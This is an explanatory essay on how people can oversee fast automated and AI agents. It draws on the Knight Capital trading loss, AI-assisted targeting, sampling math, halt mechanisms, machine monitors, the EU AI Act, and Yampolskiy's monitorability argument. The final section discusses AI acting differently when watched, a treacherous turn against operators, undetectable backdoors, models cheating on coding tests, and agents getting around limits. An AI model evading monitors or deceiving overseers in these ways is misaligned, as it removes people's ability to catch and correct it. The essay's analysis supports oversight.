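On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had updated the software that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new orders switched it on. The function did not register when it had filled the customers' orders, so it kept buying and selling. The system made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 orders.

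This software followed fixed rules and was much simpler than an agent, but it also acted faster than its overseers could follow. Before trading began, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Once the losses started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off the old function on those servers too.

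The SEC found that Knight's main tool for monitoring its positions raised no automatic alerts and relied on people to notice problems. It also found that Knight broke a rule requiring brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders before they reach the market. Knight attributed the losses to a problem with installing trading software. The company paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

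Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, and its staff's first attempt at a fix made the problem worse, so reacting faster would not have been enough to save it. An automatic limit on the value of its trades could have stopped the losses before anyone understood the cause.

### Targeting in the Iran war

During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the cause is still in dispute. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26.

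Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

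A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate alone doesn't prove that people approved targets carelessly, because seven analysts working around the clock could have spent ten minutes on each. Planners may also have examined some targets before the war. To judge the oversight, investigators would need to find out when someone had last verified the information about the school, what the reviewers saw, how long they had, and who received the warnings.

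The accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because software can work as designed and a person can approve every strike while the information about a building is out of date. The person then makes the final decision but cannot tell that it is wrong.

### Showing the group instead of its members

When there are too many agents to follow individually, an interface can display the state of the whole group. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), one operator supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones that behaved like bees looking for a new hive. The drones in each group searched for sites, rated them and gradually agreed on one. The operator helped each group choose the best site within 500 metres and had to prevent two groups from moving to the same place.

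Researchers tested two displays for drone groups, one that drew every drone and one that showed each group abstractly. They combined each display with two different decision methods for the drones, and no single combination was the most transparent. In an earlier evaluation, the abstract display had done better, and people of differing abilities had performed about equally well with it.

The operator could work this way because the drones in a group were interchangeable and shared one decision. A drone that misjudged a site had little influence on the other 199. But if 200 deletion agents act separately, each agent's mistakes harm the customers it handles, and an average would hide them. A group display for such agents should add up the consequences, for example by showing that they have deleted 90 current subscribers in total.

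With a group display, the overseer chooses the group's goal and limits instead of judging individual actions, and intervenes when she knows something the group does not. Roundtree and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a group did best with little human influence when its information was reliable, but needed a lot of it when the information was inaccurate or incomplete.

### Checking a sample

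An overseer who can't check every run can check some at random. If a share p of all runs contains a certain fault, the chance that a sample of n runs includes at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Reviewing a random sample of runs is a good way to find common faults, but not rare ones. If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one run with the fault. At 6 minutes per run, a reviewer would need 30 hours to read them all. If the fault occurs in one run in 10,000, she would need a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance.

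The overseer also has to recognise the fault when she sees it. In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers. At that rate, she would need to check about 550 runs, instead of 300, for the same chance of catching a fault that occurs in 1% of runs.

She can review the cases most likely to be wrong instead of a random sample. How much work this saves depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how many reviewers a company will need.

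By checking a sample of runs, the overseer can judge whether to keep trusting the process, and she can change the agent's instructions or withdraw the agent. Sampling doesn't help a customer whose account was damaged in an unchecked run, unless the company can restore the account.

### Delays and halts

The simplest protection for those customers is to make deletion reversible. The agent could move accounts to a holding area, and the company could erase them 30 days later. The agent would still finish in seconds, but the overseer would have a month to notice that subscribers were missing. She would only have to decide whether to make the deletion permanent.

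A delay helps only if somebody looks during it. Cummings and Mitchell's operators had 30 seconds to veto each weapon release and still lost track of the aircraft. The delay should therefore be as long as people take to discover a problem, which may be weeks for a customer who seldom logs in. However, Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lets an operator ignore it for longer but may defeat the purpose of having it. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly notes that oversight in general can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using an agent.

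Some actions can't be delayed or undone, so overseers also need a way to stop an agent quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At the rate Knight lost its $460 million, 35 seconds of losses would have come to about $6 million.

But the 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. If a monitor takes 30 minutes to report a problem, a faster halt barely shortens the total delay. Stopping can also cause damage, for example if the deletion agent has erased the accounts but not yet archived their invoices.

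An automatic limit takes effect without waiting for a person to order a stop. The company could set the database to block further deletions after the first 400, or after the first deletion of an account with a current subscription. People would set these limits in advance, when they have time to think, and decide whether the agent may continue after a limit is reached.

Stopping agents is harder when several organisations' agents work together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that no single organisation can then control the whole system. For example, a company could halt its own account-deletion agent, but a partner's agent might already have passed the list of deleted accounts to other systems.

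### Letting machines review first

Only software can read everything that fast agents produce, and AI companies already rely on it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, based on public descriptions of the companies' practices. At OpenAI, a model reviewed about 99.9% of the traffic from internal coding agents and returned results about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read roughly 30 summaries a week from a system with several layers.

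Reviews this late may come after the company has accepted the code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to assess agents while they run, because nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do. A monitor fast enough to block actions would help, but it would also have to avoid stopping harmless work, which is difficult when nearly all actions are harmless.

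Human review can also weaken. A coding agent usually submits its work with its own explanation, and reviewers tend to accept the intention it states. Staff also gradually add exceptions to permissions, drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the amount of code grows. Each decision may be sensible, but all of them reduce the margin of safety. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines this kind of decline with a method for checking whether ordinary variation in people's work can cause an accident even when every control works as designed.

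*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that a reviewing model may share the weaknesses of the agent it reviews, and that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them. Models also need to write down less and less of their reasoning, which is a problem for monitors that rely on reading it.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) suggests what remains for people to do when agents build and run a software platform. The study followed one operator, who could check visible behaviour well by trying out the software before release. The clearest failures occurred where the operator relied on reports from other software, as with backups, audits, monitoring and automatic recovery. Additional AI reviewers were useful, but the operator couldn't assume they were right.

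People still have to decide what the monitor looks for, how much evidence its verdict needs and what happens after an alert, and they have to test the monitor. For the deletion agent, the overseer could hide a few current subscribers in a test list and see whether the monitor finds them, or check that a backup works by restoring it.

### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. The requirement was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

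Under Article 14, an overseer must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely, with a button or a similar procedure

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

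These duties resemble the conditions researchers propose for effective oversight, but Article 14 does not limit how many systems one person may oversee or set a minimum time for a decision. It does require oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator could argue that one person is not able to monitor 60 fast agents. Remaining aware of automation bias, as the article requires, does not necessarily prevent it. A working stop button also does not help if the overseer learns of a problem too late to use it.

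Article 14 sets a minimum number of human reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

The Act would not have settled either of the two cases above, because it excludes military systems and does not list share trading as a high-risk use. EU rules on algorithmic trading are more specific about time, requiring firms to be able to cancel all their open orders immediately and to generate monitoring alerts within five seconds. The account-deletion agent would probably not count as high-risk either, so its company would have to set its own standard.

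*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that agents already act too fast and do too much for the legally responsible person to supervise, even when that person has only one agent. A law can hold someone responsible for an agent's actions without giving them a realistic chance to prevent the harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes how this can happen in an office that officially keeps a human in the loop. The person may see too little, get involved too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it.

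### Whether anyone can monitor advanced AI

Yampolskiy (2024) argues in *On monitorability of AI* that it is impossible to monitor advanced AI well enough to predict some of its capabilities before they appear. His definition requires a monitor to predict accurately, for any input, which advanced capabilities the system might show, so that people can intervene first. This is a stricter requirement than detecting misconduct from the evidence an agent leaves.

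He argues that AI systems can act faster than people can react, and that there may one day be trillions of them. He also argues that models acquire skills their developers did not plan and may not test for, and that a system may behave differently when it notices it is being watched. It might also cooperate until it is powerful enough to turn against its operators, a possibility known as the treacherous turn.

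He also cites work by Goldwasser and colleagues on hidden backdoors. They proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a way to change its output that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the model's code.

These arguments make a strong case that nobody can guarantee a complete forecast of what an advanced system can do. They also show why a good record is limited evidence of safety. An overseer who samples 300 harmless runs learns little about whether the agent would misbehave in rare circumstances or when it believed no one was checking.

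But much of the conclusion follows from the strict definition. Yampolskiy writes that emergent properties cannot, by definition, be detected in advance. Managers can't predict everything a human employee is able to do either, but they still prevent and detect a good deal of misconduct. The backdoor result shows that undetectable backdoors are possible, but not how common they are or that other kinds of misconduct leave no evidence. Monitors have caught models cheating on coding tests, and investigators reconstructed most of the attack on Hugging Face from its records.

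The arguments from speed apply mainly to people who try to follow events as they happen. A spending limit or a database permission works at machine speed, and nobody has to predict what the agent will try. Such a limit can still fail if the agent finds a way around it, which is where Yampolskiy's point about unknown capabilities matters most. The attack on Hugging Face began with agents that were supposed to be working separately.

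Yampolskiy accepts that narrower systems may be easier to monitor, and he lists measures that could reduce the risk without eliminating it, including complete logs, automated oversight, AI systems that monitor one another, and designs made of smaller parts. His argument is a good reason for an overseer to give an agent few permissions until its work requires more, because she cannot know everything the agent could do with them.
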